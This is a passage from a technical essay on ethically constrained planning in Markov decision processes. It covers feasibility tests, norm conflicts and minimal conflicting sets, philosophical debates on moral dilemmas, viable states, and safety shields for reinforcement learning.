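for every state $s$, action $a$ and forbidden state $f$. Wherever the agent never goes, $\mu(s,a)$ is zero and the equation holds automatically, so the program covers only visited states.

Suppose the crowd closes in behind the robot at the market stall, so that both driving on and turning back could injure someone. Under the rule on policies, no policy complies, because every policy must assign an action to the stall. The program still has a solution, which is to take Long and avoid the market. That seems the more sensible answer, but it leaves the robot's behaviour at the stall undefined, because recovering the policy there means dividing zero by zero. If a wrong turn takes the robot to the stall anyway, the solution doesn't rule out even the worst action there. A designer can prevent this by deleting the prohibited actions everywhere before solving an ordinary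 MDP, which works in every state from which the agent can keep complying.

For the second theory, Svegliato and colleagues drew on W. D. Ross's account of prima facie duties, which bind us unless other duties outweigh them. This gives the limit on expected penalties, which needs only one inequality of the form already shown. The paper's rule adds up penalties without discounting, but the occupancies in its program are discounted. If an agent collects one penalty point on each of ten steps, its total under the rule is 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the program's total is only 6.5, so with a tolerance of 7 the agent would pass the program's test while breaking the rule.

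The third theory is virtue ethics, which the paper models as imitation. The designer supplies sequences of states and actions from moral exemplars, and the agent may take an action in a state only if some exemplar did so. The rule on policies applies in every state, so if the examples leave out even one state, no policy complies. The program is again less strict, because it needs examples only for the states that the agent visits.

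In the program, the rule is $\mu(s,a) \le 1$ for actions that an exemplar took and $\mu(s,a) \le 0$ for all others. The limit of 0 is right, but the limit of 1 is too low because an occupancy can exceed 1 when the agent repeats an action. A robot that waits five minutes at a crossing, exactly as its exemplar did, has an occupancy of about 4.1 for waiting with $\gamma = 0.9$. The cap would exclude this policy for repeating a good action. Read literally, the cap would also make it hard for a car to stay parked at its destination. The simulated cars did reach their destinations, so the software may handle this differently.

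The designer can easily fix this by dropping the cap on exemplary actions and keeping only the zeros. Another fix is to multiply all occupancies by $1-\gamma$, as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) does. The scaled occupancies add up to 1, so a cap of 1 excludes no policy.

Svegliato and colleagues also argue that any moral principle can be written in terms of occupancies, because the occupancies determine the policy. But as the stall example shows, occupancies determine the policy only in states the agent visits. A principle written this way may also be nonlinear, which Svegliato and colleagues expect could happen with utilitarianism or Kantianism. The designer then needs nonlinear methods, many of which can stop at a local optimum or fail to find a compliant policy without proving that none exists.

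### What compliance cost in the driving simulations

Svegliato and colleagues simulated a car driving through a small city with streets, county roads and highways, where every road had a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. They measured the price of morality on three routes as a percentage of the best unconstrained policy's value.

| Constraint | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
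| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: also normal speed among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars: cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars: cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The prices range from 7.15% to 94.43%. The car's reward was based on driving time, so a price of 94% means roughly that the journey took almost twice as long.

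Two of the rows are identical because the stricter list of forbidden states and the cautious exemplars, which come from very different ethical theories, both leave normal speed among few pedestrians and low speed among many as the car's fastest options. How much a constraint hinders the agent's objective depends on the actions it removes, whatever ethical theory it comes from.

The last row does not fit the paper's definition. Proactive exemplars avoided highways and crowded places such as the school. If the car may copy any exemplar, adding proactive ones should only give it more permitted actions, so the price could not rise. The price rose on every route, so the simulation presumably required the car to be cautious and proactive at once.

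The price also depended heavily on the route. Under that last constraint, it was three times as high on route 2 as on route 3, although route 3 had the highest price under every other constraint.

In the study where seven experts wrote a constraint faster than they edited a reward, the car could break a speed rule at most once per trip in expectation and could never drive fast among many pedestrians. Every policy that the experts produced with a constraint had exactly one violation, because a linear program uses the whole tolerance whenever violations save time. People who say "at most one" may want fewer, in which case they would need to encode that preference in the program. None of the experts had experience in ethics, and they all worked on the same small city, so other designers and tasks might give different results.

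### Later frameworks

*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, a follow-up by the same team (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein), adds constraints about other people. It simulates a car with right of way where two lanes merge into one. The car can let in another from the other lane or continue. Each car loses one point for every time step it waits, so the tolerances below are roughly in time steps of delay.

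Under their Golden Rule, no action may reduce any other driver's expected value by more than the tolerance. When the problem included an extra risk of accidents, no policy complied at tolerances below 0.50. Their veil of ignorance limits the gap between the agent's value and that of other drivers in the same position, disregarding facts such as who has right of way. No policy complied at tolerances below a threshold that ranged from 1.50 to 1.78, depending on which facts the agent had to disregard. A policy could always satisfy act utilitarianism, which requires the action with the highest total value for everyone.

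Nashed and colleagues consider it an advantage that a constraint can turn out to be impossible to satisfy, because this gives designers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is appropriate at all. The advantage is lost if designers ignore this warning and raise the tolerance until a solution appears, which is the quickest way to get one.

With about 100 states per car and a moral community of four, computing a policy took under a second. Working out the constraints often took longer than solving the program, because the designer must estimate how each action affects every state of every other driver.

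*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache et al., 2024) avoids the feasibility question by setting no limit on harm. The agent first finds the policies that cause the least harm, then chooses the one that does the most good. Repairing harm counts in a policy's favour, but slightly less than not causing the harm. Some policy always causes the least harm, so there is nothing to test, but the designer also gets no warning when every policy causes more harm than is acceptable.

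### When the test becomes difficult

The linear program assumes that the agent may randomise. Many people besides the shoppers in the market will object to that. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* remarks that a website or an autonomous car that randomises is hard to explain and to hold accountable.

If only deterministic policies are acceptable, testing whether a compliant one exists becomes NP-hard. A method that was fast on every instance would therefore also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. The blog post proves this using a classic puzzle from that family, which is to find a round trip that visits each of $N$ shops exactly once using only certain streets.

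The robot earns 1 point each time it leaves its depot, with $\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A deterministic policy that returns to the depot every $m$ steps has a value of $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. Two inequalities, one for "at least" and one for "at most", require the value to be exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, so the robot must return after exactly $N$ steps. It cannot visit any shop twice on the way, because a deterministic policy would make the same choice again and loop forever without reaching the depot. It therefore visits all $N$ places once, counting the depot, and the policy solves the puzzle. A randomised policy might reach the same value by mixing shorter and longer loops, even where no such round trip exists, so the argument does not apply to the linear program.

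Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, prove that checking whether a policy without randomization or memory can meet a given set of targets is NP-complete, even with two objectives. This result covers a delivery robot with one target for its task and one limit on harm.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and practical problems may be easier. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turn the search into a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no unknown for each state and action can ensure that only one action in each state has a positive occupancy. Good solvers exist for such programs, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

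Makarova and Abbas also restrict themselves to deterministic policies. One of their constraints requires a robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. A compliant policy exists exactly when the highest probability that any policy attains is at least 0.85, which is easy to check. Finding the best compliant policy is harder. Their algorithm changes one action at a time and guarantees only a policy that no single permitted change would improve. In a test with just six states, the algorithm found the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting.

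Using different discount factors can cause a similar difficulty. A designer might discount deliveries but give late injuries the same weight as early ones, or nearly the same. Each discount factor has its own set of occupancies, so one set is no longer enough. The blog post cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that testing feasibility is NP-hard when the number of different discount factors grows with the number of states. The theorem does not show that the problem is NP-hard with only two.

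Everything so far also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. If the robot cannot see round the next stall, it has to act on probabilities about where people are standing. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, so a program with one unknown per state and action no longer describes the robot's choices. The problem is much harder even over a fixed number of steps. For endless processes it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly tell in every case whether some policy reaches a given threshold. With discounting, designers can still compute approximate answers, because steps in the distant future hardly count. An approximate answer may be enough unless the best policy lies very close to the limit.

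### When the probabilities are uncertain

The program also needs the transition probabilities, as *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states before giving its version. In practice, somebody has to estimate these probabilities.

For the delivery robot, the answer depends on the estimated chance of injury on Short. A target of 7 requires the robot to take Short two times in three, which keeps the risk within the 0.05 limit only if the chance of injury on Short is at most 0.075. Suppose engineers run 100 realistic simulated trips and count 10 injuries. Their best estimate of that chance is 0.10, which would make the target and the limit incompatible. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18, and the two are compatible at its lower end. The certificate proves that the target is impossible if the chance is 0.10, but 100 trips are too few to rule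 out a chance of 0.075 or less.

The description of how the agent affects others can also be wrong. Nashed and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by replacing parts of their merging car's model with uninformative guesses. With the full model, always continuing complied with the Golden Rule only at tolerances of 0.48 or more. When they removed the car's information about how its moves affected other drivers, always continuing complied even at a tolerance of zero. When they instead removed its information about where the other cars were, no policy complied at any tolerance below 60.

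## Norms that conflict, and the principle that ought implies can

When no policy complies with every norm, the cause may be a single norm that is impossible to satisfy. Often, though, the norms conflict, meaning that each has a compliant policy but no policy complies with all of them.

Suppose the delivery robot now carries urgent medicine, so leaving it in the depot breaks a duty to the patient. Long is no longer perfectly safe either, and has a 0.01 chance of injuring someone. Four norms apply to the trip:

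| Norm | Short | Long | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the medicine | complies | complies | breaks it |
| Never risk injury | breaks it | breaks it | complies |
| Keep out of the market | breaks it | complies | complies |
| Spend at most three minutes on the road | complies | breaks it | complies |

Every norm has at least one compliant policy, but "never risk injury" permits only Stay, which "deliver" forbids, so these two norms conflict. Choosing a policy by lottery doesn't resolve the conflict, because a lottery complies with an absolute norm only if every policy it might select complies.

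### Where a conflict comes from

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines moral conflict for an agent whose actions have deterministic outcomes. The agent's values, such as "never do anything dangerous" or "at some point reach the destination", are written as temporal logic formulas. The agent faces a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies all of them. The values can include ordinary goals, so the definition also covers conflicts between a norm and the task.

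A conflict can have three sources:

- **The start state.** In the paper's example, someone is blocking a hospital robot that delivers blood. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying. "Annoy nobody" and "arrive without delay" therefore conflict, but they would not if the corridor were clear.
- **The laws of the environment.** In a physical conflict, the values clash from every start state, given what the agent's actions do. For example, a robot cannot be at its depot one minute from now and at the hospital a minute later if that trip takes five minutes. A faster robot might manage it.
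- **The values themselves.** In a logical conflict, the values clash in every possible environment. "Enter the ward at some point" and "never enter the ward" are an example.

The source of a conflict determines what a designer would have to change to remove it. Clearing the corridor removes the first conflict and better machinery removes the second, but only rewriting the values removes the third. The medicine robot's conflict also depends on its start state, since a robot that began at the patient's door could deliver without risk.

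Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can do it with a moderate amount of memory, but no known method is always fast. Linear programs find compliant policies quickly, but they work from a list of every state. Grandi and colleagues instead describe a state by a list of yes-or-no facts, so a short description can cover a huge number of states, and thirty facts already give over a billion.

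Their framework also has no probabilities. A plan either satisfies a value or does not, so the framework cannot express a 0.01 chance of injury. A definition of conflict that covers such risks has to refer to policies and tolerances instead of plans.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

A designer who checks a long list of norms two at a time can miss a conflict. The three norms other than "never risk injury" are an example. Long satisfies "deliver" and "keep out of the market", Short satisfies "deliver" and the three-minute limit, and Stay satisfies the limit and "keep out of the market". Every pair is compatible, but no policy satisfies all three norms.

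Suppose the available policies are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three norms permit $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ respectively. Any two of the norms share one permitted policy, but no policy satisfies all three, so checking pairs can miss a conflict. Checking larger groups can miss one too. If there are $n$ policies and each of $n$ norms forbids a different one, any $n-1$ of the norms are compatible but the full set is not. The designer therefore has to test the whole set at once, which is also less work than testing all the pairs.

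Tolerances can remove this kind of conflict. Suppose the town accepts a violation of each of the three norms with some probability. A lottery between Short, Long and Stay violates exactly one norm whichever policy it selects, so the three probabilities of violation add up to 1. If the tolerance is one third for every norm, an even lottery complies with all of them. If it is any lower, no lottery does. (Patients may have views about a robot that leaves their medicine in the depot one time in three.)

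### Minimal conflicting sets

Knowing that twenty norms conflict is of limited use if only two of them cause the conflict. A minimal conflicting set is a set of norms that no policy can satisfy together, but removing any one makes the rest compatible. The medicine robot's norms include two such sets. One consists of "deliver" and "never risk injury". The other consists of "deliver", "keep out of the market" and the three-minute limit.

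A designer can find a minimal conflicting set by elimination. Starting with all the norms, the designer leaves one out and tests whether the others still conflict. If they do, the designer discards that norm for good. If they do not, the designer puts it back. After each norm has been tested once, those that remain form the set. With the robot's four norms, "deliver" stays because the others are compatible without it. The market rule and the three-minute limit can both go, because "deliver" and "never risk injury" still conflict without them. Testing the norms in another order may lead the designer to the other set.

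If the norms are limits on expected penalties, the certificate of infeasibility already narrows the search for conflicting norms. It gives each norm a weight, and the norms with positive weights cannot all be satisfied together.

To make compliance possible, the designer must drop or relax at least one norm from every minimal conflicting set. For the robot, dropping "deliver" is enough. A designer who wants to keep "deliver" must drop "never risk injury" and one of the two traffic rules. Grandi and colleagues instead look for the largest compatible sets, meaning those to which no value can be added without a conflict. The robot has three such sets. Stay satisfies everything except "deliver", Long satisfies "deliver" and the market rule, and Short satisfies "deliver" and the three-minute limit.

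This diagnosis identifies which norms conflict but not which should be dropped. "Deliver" belongs to both of the robot's minimal conflicting sets, so it is the most convenient norm to drop, but not necessarily the least important. In a starker example from Grandi and colleagues, an agent cannot satisfy both "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". Each value on its own is then a largest compatible set, so the two count as equally good choices. Choosing between them requires some ranking of the norms.

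### The argument that duties cannot conflict

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether real duties can conflict in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a moral dilemma as a case in which an agent ought to do each of two acts, can do each but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. The last condition excludes many ordinary conflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether you should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. The duty to return property conflicts with the duty to prevent harm, but preventing harm is clearly more important, so this is not a dilemma.

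In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and threatens to kill both if she refuses. The same rule requires her to save each child, so she cannot resolve the conflict by ranking one rule above another. Whether the case fits the definition of a norm conflict depends on how the rule is written. "Save both children" is a single norm that she cannot satisfy, while a separate norm for each child gives two norms that conflict.

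The best-known argument against dilemmas derives a contradiction from five premises. Let $A$ be delivering the medicine and $B$ exposing nobody to risk.

1. The agent ought to do $A$.
2. The agent ought to do $B$.
3. The agent cannot do both.
4. If an agent ought to do each of two acts, it ought to do both. Philosophers call this agglomeration.
5. If an agent ought to do something, it can do it. This is the principle that ought implies can.

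Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that the agent ought to do both $A$ and $B$. Premises 3 and 5 imply that this is false, so at least one premise is wrong. Premise 3 is a factual claim, which a linear program can settle for the robot, and the other four are philosophical.

### Denying that dilemmas exist

Earl Conee holds that premises 1 and 2 cannot both be true when 3 is. Vallentyne (1992) sets out Conee's argument in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*. An obligatory act is one that the agent must do to satisfy morality, and any such act is part of every morally best life that the agent can still lead. Since no life contains two incompatible acts, two incompatible acts cannot both be obligatory.

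Vallentyne objects that this assumes that morality is comparative, so that the best available option is always good enough. Morality might instead set an absolute standard, such as never breaking a promise. He compares it to a club whose rules absolutely prohibit breaking promises. A member who has made two incompatible promises will break the rules whatever they do, but the rules are still coherent. Vallentyne concludes that logic alone cannot show that there is always a permissible act, because that depends on what morality requires.

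Moral constraints on policies differ in the same way. A requirement to achieve the highest moral score is comparative, while forbidden states and tolerances set absolute standards. When every policy fails an absolute standard, philosophers call the situation a prohibition dilemma, because everything the agent could do is forbidden.

### Denying that obligations combine

Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) quotes his reason, which is that people who know they are in a conflict think they ought to do each of the two things, but nobody thinks they ought to do both. Williams was concerned with conflicts that arise from the facts, and he set aside conflicts between principles that no conceivable world could satisfy together, which Grandi and colleagues would call logical conflicts.

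Beirlaen thinks that giving up agglomeration altogether goes too far, and uses an example from John Horty. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or do alternative service, but Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to do alternative service, but reaching that conclusion requires combining the two obligations. Beirlaen proposes combining obligations only when the agent can fulfil both. This permits the conclusion about Smith, who can fulfil both of his, but the medicine robot's obligations do not combine because it cannot both deliver and avoid all risk.

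This works for two obligations but causes a problem when there are three that are compatible only in pairs. The robot can deliver and keep out of the market, so it ought to do both, which requires Long. It can deliver within the three-minute limit, so it ought to do that too, which requires Short. By the same reasoning, it ought to keep out of the market and observe the limit, which requires Stay. The proposal avoids a contradiction, but each of the robot's three duties requires a different policy, so no single policy can fulfil them all. Beirlaen leaves the detailed logic to future work.

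### Prima facie duties

On W. D. Ross's view, premises 1 and 2 are true only of prima facie duties, which other duties can outweigh. The contradiction requires all-things-considered duties, which still hold after everything has been weighed. If delivering the medicine matters more than avoiding a 0.01 risk, the robot has no all-things-considered duty to avoid that risk. Knoks and Slavkovik draw a related distinction between reasons, which can be stronger or weaker, and verdicts such as "right" and "wrong", which have no degrees. On that view, a written norm may record only a reason.

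Brink (1994) argues in *Moral conflict and its structure* that when neither duty outweighs the other, the only all-things-considered duty is to satisfy one or the other. This seems right when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. For the medicine robot, however, a duty to "deliver or avoid all risk" permits Short, Long and Stay. It permits Short even though Long also delivers the medicine, at a tenth of the risk. An either-or duty ignores how badly the agent fails at the duty it doesn't satisfy, so the designer would have to add something like "and keep the risk as low as delivery allows".

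### Denying that ought implies can

A few philosophers, including E. J. Lemmon, accept that moral dilemmas exist and reject the principle that ought implies can. This blocks the five-premise argument, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another that uses neither that principle nor agglomeration. It assumes that an agent ought to do whatever is physically necessary to meet its obligations, and that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The robot can avoid all risk only by not delivering, so if it ought to avoid all risk, it ought not to deliver. But it also ought to deliver, so delivering is both obligatory and forbidden. Someone who believes in dilemmas therefore has to reject one of these assumptions too, and both are harder to doubt than agglomeration or ought implies can.

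Those who believe moral dilemmas exist also appeal to how people feel afterwards. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. Whichever he chose, he would feel guilty, and guilt seems appropriate only if he did something wrong. Opponents reply that the appropriate feeling may be regret instead. An army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain but has not acted wrongly.

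Both sides can accept that the agent owes something afterwards. Ross thought that someone who breaks a small promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they let down. In a sequential problem, the designer can write this duty as a further norm. For instance, if the robot leaves the medicine in the depot, it must at least alert the hospital.

### Marcus's test of consistency

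Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas do not make a moral code inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two versions of her test for consistency. In the first, a set of rules is consistent if there is a possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. In the second, it is consistent if there are possible circumstances in which no conflict arises. The second version is weaker because a single conflict-free situation is enough.

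In Grandi and colleagues' terms, rules fail the weaker version only if they logically conflict. They pass the stronger version only if there is some environment in which no start state leads to a conflict. The medicine robot's four norms pass both, because in some possible town a safe two-minute road runs to every patient without going near a market.

That is enough to show that the norms do not contradict each other, which is what Marcus wanted to establish, but it is too weak for an agent that has to act. The encyclopedia's example is a defence attorney who must keep her client's secrets but must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. She could meet both obligations in a world where clients never lie, but that does not help her if her own client lies. An agent's designer needs to hold the actual environment fixed and ask whether a compliant policy exists from each state in which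 the agent may start.

According to Greenspan (1983), Marcus held that a moral code also needs a second-order principle telling agents to avoid situations of conflict. An agent can follow this principle only while some course of action still avoids the conflict, so in a sequential problem it applies to choices made well before the norms conflict.

### Assuming that an ethical policy exists

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues make two assumptions to exclude conflicts. The first is that a moral value contains no mutually exclusive norms, because it would otherwise contain genuine dilemmas. The second is that an ethical policy exists, which, as they note, ethicists summarise as "Ought implies can".

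The assumption that norms are not mutually exclusive does not guarantee that some policy satisfies them all. "Deliver" and "never risk injury" are compatible in themselves, but no policy satisfies both on the robot's roads. Conflicts can also come from how a designer models actions. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' reward scheme, an agent obliged to take an available action loses a point for taking any other. Suppose a robot is obliged to stop at a crossing and to ring its bell there. If the model treats stopping and ringing as separate actions, the robot breaks an obligation whichever it chooses.

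They set dilemmas aside for a reason they paraphrase from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Because a true dilemma has good arguments for every possible solution, they argue, artificial agents cannot do more harm than humans, even if the agents decide wrongly.

This argument applies at most to true dilemmas, but the assumption it supports also covers the many norm conflicts that have a clearly wrong answer. An agent that must either kill someone or leave a door open faces a conflict between norms, and there is no good argument for killing. Even in a true dilemma, the comparison with humans needs more support. Good arguments for delivering the medicine and for leaving it in the depot do not justify taking Short when Long is available. An agent could also face the same dilemma thousands of times a day, far more often than any person would, and always resolve it against the same people.

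The principle that ought implies can does not by itself justify the assumption that one policy complies with all the norms. Applied to each norm separately, it implies only that each has a compliant policy, which is true even when norms conflict. To justify the assumption, a designer also needs agglomeration, the premise that Williams rejected.

Even with agglomeration, the principle implies only that an agent can do whatever it ought to do, all things considered. The designer's list of norms may not describe what the agent ought to do. If no policy satisfies the list, the principle implies that the list is not an all-things-considered duty. The principle does not produce a compliant policy or identify the agent's real duty. The medicine robot's real duty might be to take Long, or to stay in the depot and call for a human courier.

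The principle also covers only part of what Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require of an ethical policy, which must break no norm and earn the highest score for praiseworthy action. They count acts beyond the call of duty, such as charity, as praiseworthy. Because these acts are good but not obligatory, a principle about what agents ought to do cannot show that an agent can earn the highest score without breaking a norm.

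As a condition in a theorem, the assumption is legitimate, and the paper's abstract says that the method applies where value-aligned behaviour is possible. But someone still has to check the condition for each environment, and this is easy to do. In terms of the values $V_N$ (norms) and $V_E$ (praiseworthy action), an ethical policy exists exactly when

$$\max_{\pi}\,(V_N^{\pi} + V_E^{\pi}) = \max_{\pi} V_E^{\pi}.$$

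Since $V_N$ is never above zero, the two sides can be equal only if some policy has $V_N = 0$ and also attains the highest $V_E$. Each side can be found by solving an ordinary problem with a single reward.

The robot that earned praise only for delivering insulin within three minutes fails this test. If the praise and the penalty for an injury are one point each, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 1. The algorithm in the paper does not include this check, so it would still return a reward to train on, and the robot would learn to take Short, which injures someone on one trip in ten.

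## How earlier choices make a constraint impossible to meet

An agent can also create a conflict between norms that it could have satisfied together at the start. Suppose the delivery robot is at its depot at noon and has promised to bring a bakery its flour by one o'clock. A school in the opposite direction then asks for a delivery by the same time. Each trip takes 40 minutes from the depot, and the robot's only rule is never to miss a deadline it has promised to meet. Accepting the school's request breaks no promise, but once the robot has accepted, it can keep only one of its two promises.

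### Checking one action at a time

An ethical governor, which checks actions one at a time, would let the robot accept and then set off for the bakery, since no deadline passes on the way. When the robot reaches the bakery at 12.40, it has 20 minutes left to make an 80-minute trip to the school. Vetoing an action would not help then, because no better action is available. Svegliato and colleagues, who trace the governor to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, plan over whole policies instead. A planner of this kind would find at noon that every policy beginning with "accept" leads to a missed deadline.

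The same weakness affects normative supervisors, which are programs that give a learning agent a list of the legal actions in each state. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the agent may choose a legal action that later makes a violation unavoidable. Sometimes the agent should break a rule now because complying would force a worse violation later.

Supervisors can be easy to attach to an agent, however, because they can work without a model of the environment. The one in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) translates the current situation into logic, and a theorem prover then works out which actions the norms prohibit. The translation needs no such model, but without one the supervisor cannot work out where an action will lead.

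Judging actions one at a time can also be too strict, as with the robot that blocks the pavement to let an ambulance through. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel judge the whole plan instead, though they still have to consider its individual actions. Suppose a robot clears a branch off a footpath and later drops it back. The path ends up as it began, but it would have stayed clear without the second action. Their do-no-harm principle therefore compares the plan with every version that omits some of its actions, and this plan fails.

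### Viable states

A state is viable if the agent can still meet the constraint from there for the rest of the process. For an absolute rule, this means that some policy avoids a violation for certain, however chance events turn out. A computer can find the viable states by working backwards:

1. Start with all the states and remove those in which a violation has occurred.
2. Remove every state that has no permitted action certain to lead to a remaining state.
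3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

If $K_n$ is the set of states left after $n$ rounds, the next round leaves

$$K_{n+1} = \Big\{\, s \in K_n : \sum_{s' \in K_n} T(s,a,s') = 1 \text{ for some permitted } a \,\Big\}.$$

Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the procedure must stop. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the procedure's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph of states and actions.

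The robot's problem has seven states if waiting is left out:

| State | Available actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline missed | none that help | removed in round 1 |
| At the bakery, school still waiting | any action misses the school's deadline | removed in round 2 |
| At the school, bakery still waiting | any action misses the bakery's deadline | removed in round 2 |
| At the depot with two promises | go to the bakery or the school | removed in round 3 |
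| At the depot with one promise | go to the bakery | viable |
| At the depot, school's request pending | accept or decline | viable |
| All promises kept | stop | viable |

The fourth round removes nothing, so the procedure stops. The state with the pending request remains because the robot can decline. Accepting leads to a removed state, so a robot that must never miss a deadline has to decline, although there is no rule about accepting requests.

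The procedure is correct because every remaining state has an action that is certain to lead to another remaining state, so the agent can keep taking such actions for as long as the process runs. From a removed state, every policy has some chance of violating the constraint.

The states in the table include the robot's promises and the time, because otherwise the procedure could not distinguish a robot with one promise from a robot with two.

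### When chance leads to the dead end

Now suppose a dispatcher makes the promises for the robot, and the robot's only option each morning is to sign in. It then gets one delivery with probability 0.9 and two that clash with probability 0.1. Because signing in might not lead to a viable state, the procedure removes the starting state too, and no policy can satisfy "never miss a deadline".

"Miss a deadline with probability at most 10%" is still feasible. To check this, let $p(s)$ be the smallest probability of a missed deadline that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 once a deadline has been missed and 0 once the robot has kept all its promises. In the other states,

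$$p(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,p(s').$$

$p$ is 0 with one promise and 1 with two. At sign-in, $p$ is therefore $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, which just meets the limit. A limit of 9% would be impossible to meet.

Makarova and Abbas define feasibility for norms with probability thresholds in the same way, by asking whether the policy satisfies the norm from the initial state. They admit that a particular threshold can look arbitrary, but say that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of a system's components and a wider safety case. Because the test applies at the initial state, the robot still complies on a morning when it has two promises to keep and is certain to break one.

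### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks every action that could take the agent out of the viable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to use one. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one. With a post-posed shield, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

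The main example is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the controller must keep the inlet valve open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second.

Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule, but the tank could gain 6 litres before the controller may close it again. If it did, the controller could not obey both the overflow rule and the valve rule. The shield therefore stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also makes the controller open the valve when the water gets too low, since the level could fall by 3 litres while the valve has to stay closed.

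Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield enforces the rules in every environment that fits its model, and that it blocks an action only if the action would be unsafe in at least one of those environments. If the model is exact, every compliant policy remains available, so the agent can still find the best one for its task. A rougher model also allows events that cannot happen, so the shield may block safe actions.

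The model doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must include everything that could happen. The tank's shield uses only the ranges of the flows, not how likely each flow is. If a burst pipe let in 3 litres a second, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Könighofer and colleagues also stress that a shield's guarantees always depend on its model. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination, which makes the calculation much smaller. Current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

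A shield cannot keep an agent safe when the agent has no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. The robot with a dispatcher, for instance, would need a shield that tolerates some risk.

Shields of this kind also enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation becomes certain at a definite moment. "Deliver by one o'clock" is a safety property, but "deliver at some point" is not, because a robot that hasn't delivered yet could still do so later. The robot can therefore put off a delivery with no deadline forever without leaving the viable states.

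Recent software has made shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a workflow in which a single command generates the model, without the user having to write or inspect it. The software then computes the shield once, before training. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal along a slippery cliff without falling into lava. In another, it had to avoid an opponent, and the shield was computed on the assumption that the opponent would behave in the worst possible way. Both tests used simulated grid worlds, whose rules are already written in a program. For a robot in a real market, somebody would still have to write the model and check that it is correct.

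### Feasibility when an agent learns

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning study the same problem for agents that learn by trial and error. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) distinguishes states that are unsafe under every policy from states that are unsafe only under the agent's current policy. A robot with one promise might miss its deadline because it has not yet learned the way to the bakery, so a missed deadline in testing doesn't prove that the constraint was impossible to meet.

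The starting states used in training may include some from which no policy can meet the constraint. According to *Feasible Actor-Critic*, repeatedly optimising the agent from these states damages its performance, so the designer would do better to identify them before training.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers agents that solve a new planning problem at every step. A state is initially feasible if the problem has a solution there. It is endlessly feasible if every solution the agent might choose leads to another initially feasible state, and the same holds at every later step. The definition covers every solution because the agent's objective determines which one it picks.

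Suppose the robot's planner checks only that its next action will not miss a deadline. When the school's request arrives, accepting and declining both pass the check. If the robot earns points for each promise it makes, it will accept and reach a dead end. The state in which the request arrives is therefore viable but not endlessly feasible under this check. If the planner checks instead that the next action is certain to lead to a viable state, only declining passes, and the robot will have an action that passes at every later step.

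### A limit that does not survive replanning

In the cases discussed so far, an agent that stays in viable states can recalculate its plan at any time and still comply. But if the constraint is a limit on expected harm, an agent that recalculates its plan may violate it.

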